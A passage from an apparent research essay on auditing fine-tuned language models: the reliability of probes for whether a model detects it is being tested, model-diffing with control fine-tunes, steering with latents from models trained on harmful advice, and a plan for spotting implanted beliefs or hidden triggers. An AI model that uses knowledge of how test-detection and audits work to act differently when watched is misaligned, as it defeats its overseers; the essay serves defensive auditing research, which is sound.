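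AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. It is 0.5 when the direction doesn't separate the two kinds of prompt.

Noël wrote six introductions announcing a test and six describing ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical tasks. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, so a researcher who had written only one pair could have reported either trend. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. With one of the test introductions, changing the ordinary-use introduction from a private chat to an agent halfway through a job changed the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94.

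Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the trends were not just noise. When Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring prompts, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78.

To find out where the variation came from, Noël used generalizability theory, a method for separating the sources of variation in a measurement. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of the test items + interactions.

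Scoring every model with every pair of introductions and every set of items makes it possible to estimate how much variance comes from each factor and interaction. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and prompt, meaning that different prompts rank the models differently, was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items.

These variances (V) determine how reliably a researcher can rank the models using k pairs of introductions and n sets of items:

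reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×prompt / k + V_model×item / n + V_rest / kn).

With one pair and one set of items, reliability was 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54. About nine pairs would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured in these four models, no number of pairs would be enough. The exact figures are uncertain, and reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across three model families.

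Details of the analysis also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, that differed in choices such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

### Applying this to texts and baselines

The same design could work for model diffing, though this is a proposal and not an established method. The score might be the share of positions at which fine-tuning boosts words about one topic. A researcher would compute it for the suspect fine-tune and several control fine-tunes, using several kinds of reference text and more than one baseline.

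For Noël, the interaction between model and prompt was a nuisance. In model diffing, an interaction between fine-tune and text may be the finding itself, because a conditional change appears only on some texts. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Suspect, web text | Control, web text | Suspect, Spanish text | Control, Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in the suspect | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
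| Effect of the text | 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Conditional change in the suspect | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2% |

The interaction is the gap between suspect and control on Spanish text minus the gap on web text. It is zero in the top two rows and 28 percentage points in the last. A researcher who looked only at the suspect could not tell the last two rows apart.

Replacing a chat-model baseline with its pretrained ancestor, while keeping the text the same, adds the same vector to every fine-tune's activation difference, so it can't change the gap between suspect and control. The same holds for logit differences. If the gap does change, the cause must be a later step, such as keeping only the top 100 tokens, and a researcher can go back to the unranked differences.

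Another of Noël's controls could help test the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). A published probe was the average of 204 differences between paired prompts. Noël reversed the signs of a random subset of the differences and averaged again, which removes the intended meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. Part of the reason may be that a simple count of words could separate the scoring prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), so many directions that respond to wording would score well.

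For ADL, a researcher could reverse the sign of the activation difference for exactly half of the web texts before averaging. The shift common to all texts would cancel, leaving only variation between texts. ADL rescales whatever remains, so its word list would show what the tool produces from noise alone.

### Steering both models

Steering can test whether a direction affects what a model writes, which none of these checks shows. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports steering both the fine-tune and the baseline. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the baseline correctly said no. With the latent from the cake-baking comparison added, it said yes. Lower-ranked latents did not change behaviour, which makes it less likely that any strong steering would have had the same effect.

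The latent therefore does more than mark text about baking. But because it also affects the baseline, its effect is no evidence that fine-tuning created the direction. Training may only have made the fine-tune use it more. If the latent had affected only the fine-tune, the reason might have been that training changed how the fine-tune's later layers use the direction, or that the researchers chose the wrong strength for the baseline.

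Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model depends on it. In the models trained on harmful advice, adding the main latent to the baseline strongly increased misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tune reduced them less, so the fine-tune may have other ways of producing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a latent for confessing previous faults that has been found only in a fine-tuned model. This doesn't prove that the fine-tune uses the latent, or that the original model couldn't be steered to confess.

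### A plan for an unknown fine-tune

Suppose an auditor receives a chat model that someone has trained further for an unknown purpose. The chat model it came from and that model's pretrained ancestor are both public. The checks above suggest this procedure:

1. Collect four kinds of reference text: web pages, multilingual text, chats with their formatting tokens, and code or maths. Split each into two halves.
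2. Find or train four control fine-tunes of the same chat model, including one trained on plain documents and one on conversations.
3. Run the suspect, the controls and both baselines on all the text. With 1,000 texts of 30 tokens in each half, seven models process about 1.7 million tokens in total.
4. Make a separate list of boosted tokens for every combination of fine-tune, baseline and half. Write down candidate topics from one half, then look for them in the other.
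5. Sort the candidates with the table below.
6. Steer with any direction linked to a surviving candidate, and with random differences of the same length. Then test the suspected behaviour on new prompts without steering.

| Where the topic appears | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Only in the suspect, on all texts, with both baselines | The last training left a constant shift |
| Only in the suspect, on one kind of text, in both halves | The last training left a conditional change linked to that text |
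| In the suspect and the controls, with the chat baseline | A by-product of fine-tuning, or a habit of the reading tool |
| In the suspect and the controls, only with the pretrained baseline | The models inherited it from chat training |
| Only in the suspect, only with the chat baseline | The last training changed it, but chat training hides the change in the longer comparison |
| In only one half of a text | Probably chance, or a condition too rare for this much text |
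| Nowhere | No change that these texts and this tool can reveal; a hidden trigger remains possible |

Four controls are enough to expose common by-products but not to rule out chance. A suspect no different from the controls would still score highest on any given topic one time in five, or on about 20 of 100 candidate topics. More text wouldn't remove the part of this variation that comes from the training runs. The auditor should therefore compare the suspect's lead with the spread among the controls, as Khilar's standard score does for weights.

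Diff Mining's results for the model with 52 implanted beliefs cover only part of this plan. "AI" behaved like a constant shift across the three kinds of text, and "color" behaved like a conditional change, but both patterns come from that model alone. The most useful control would be the same Llama model fine-tuned on synthetic documents about something else.
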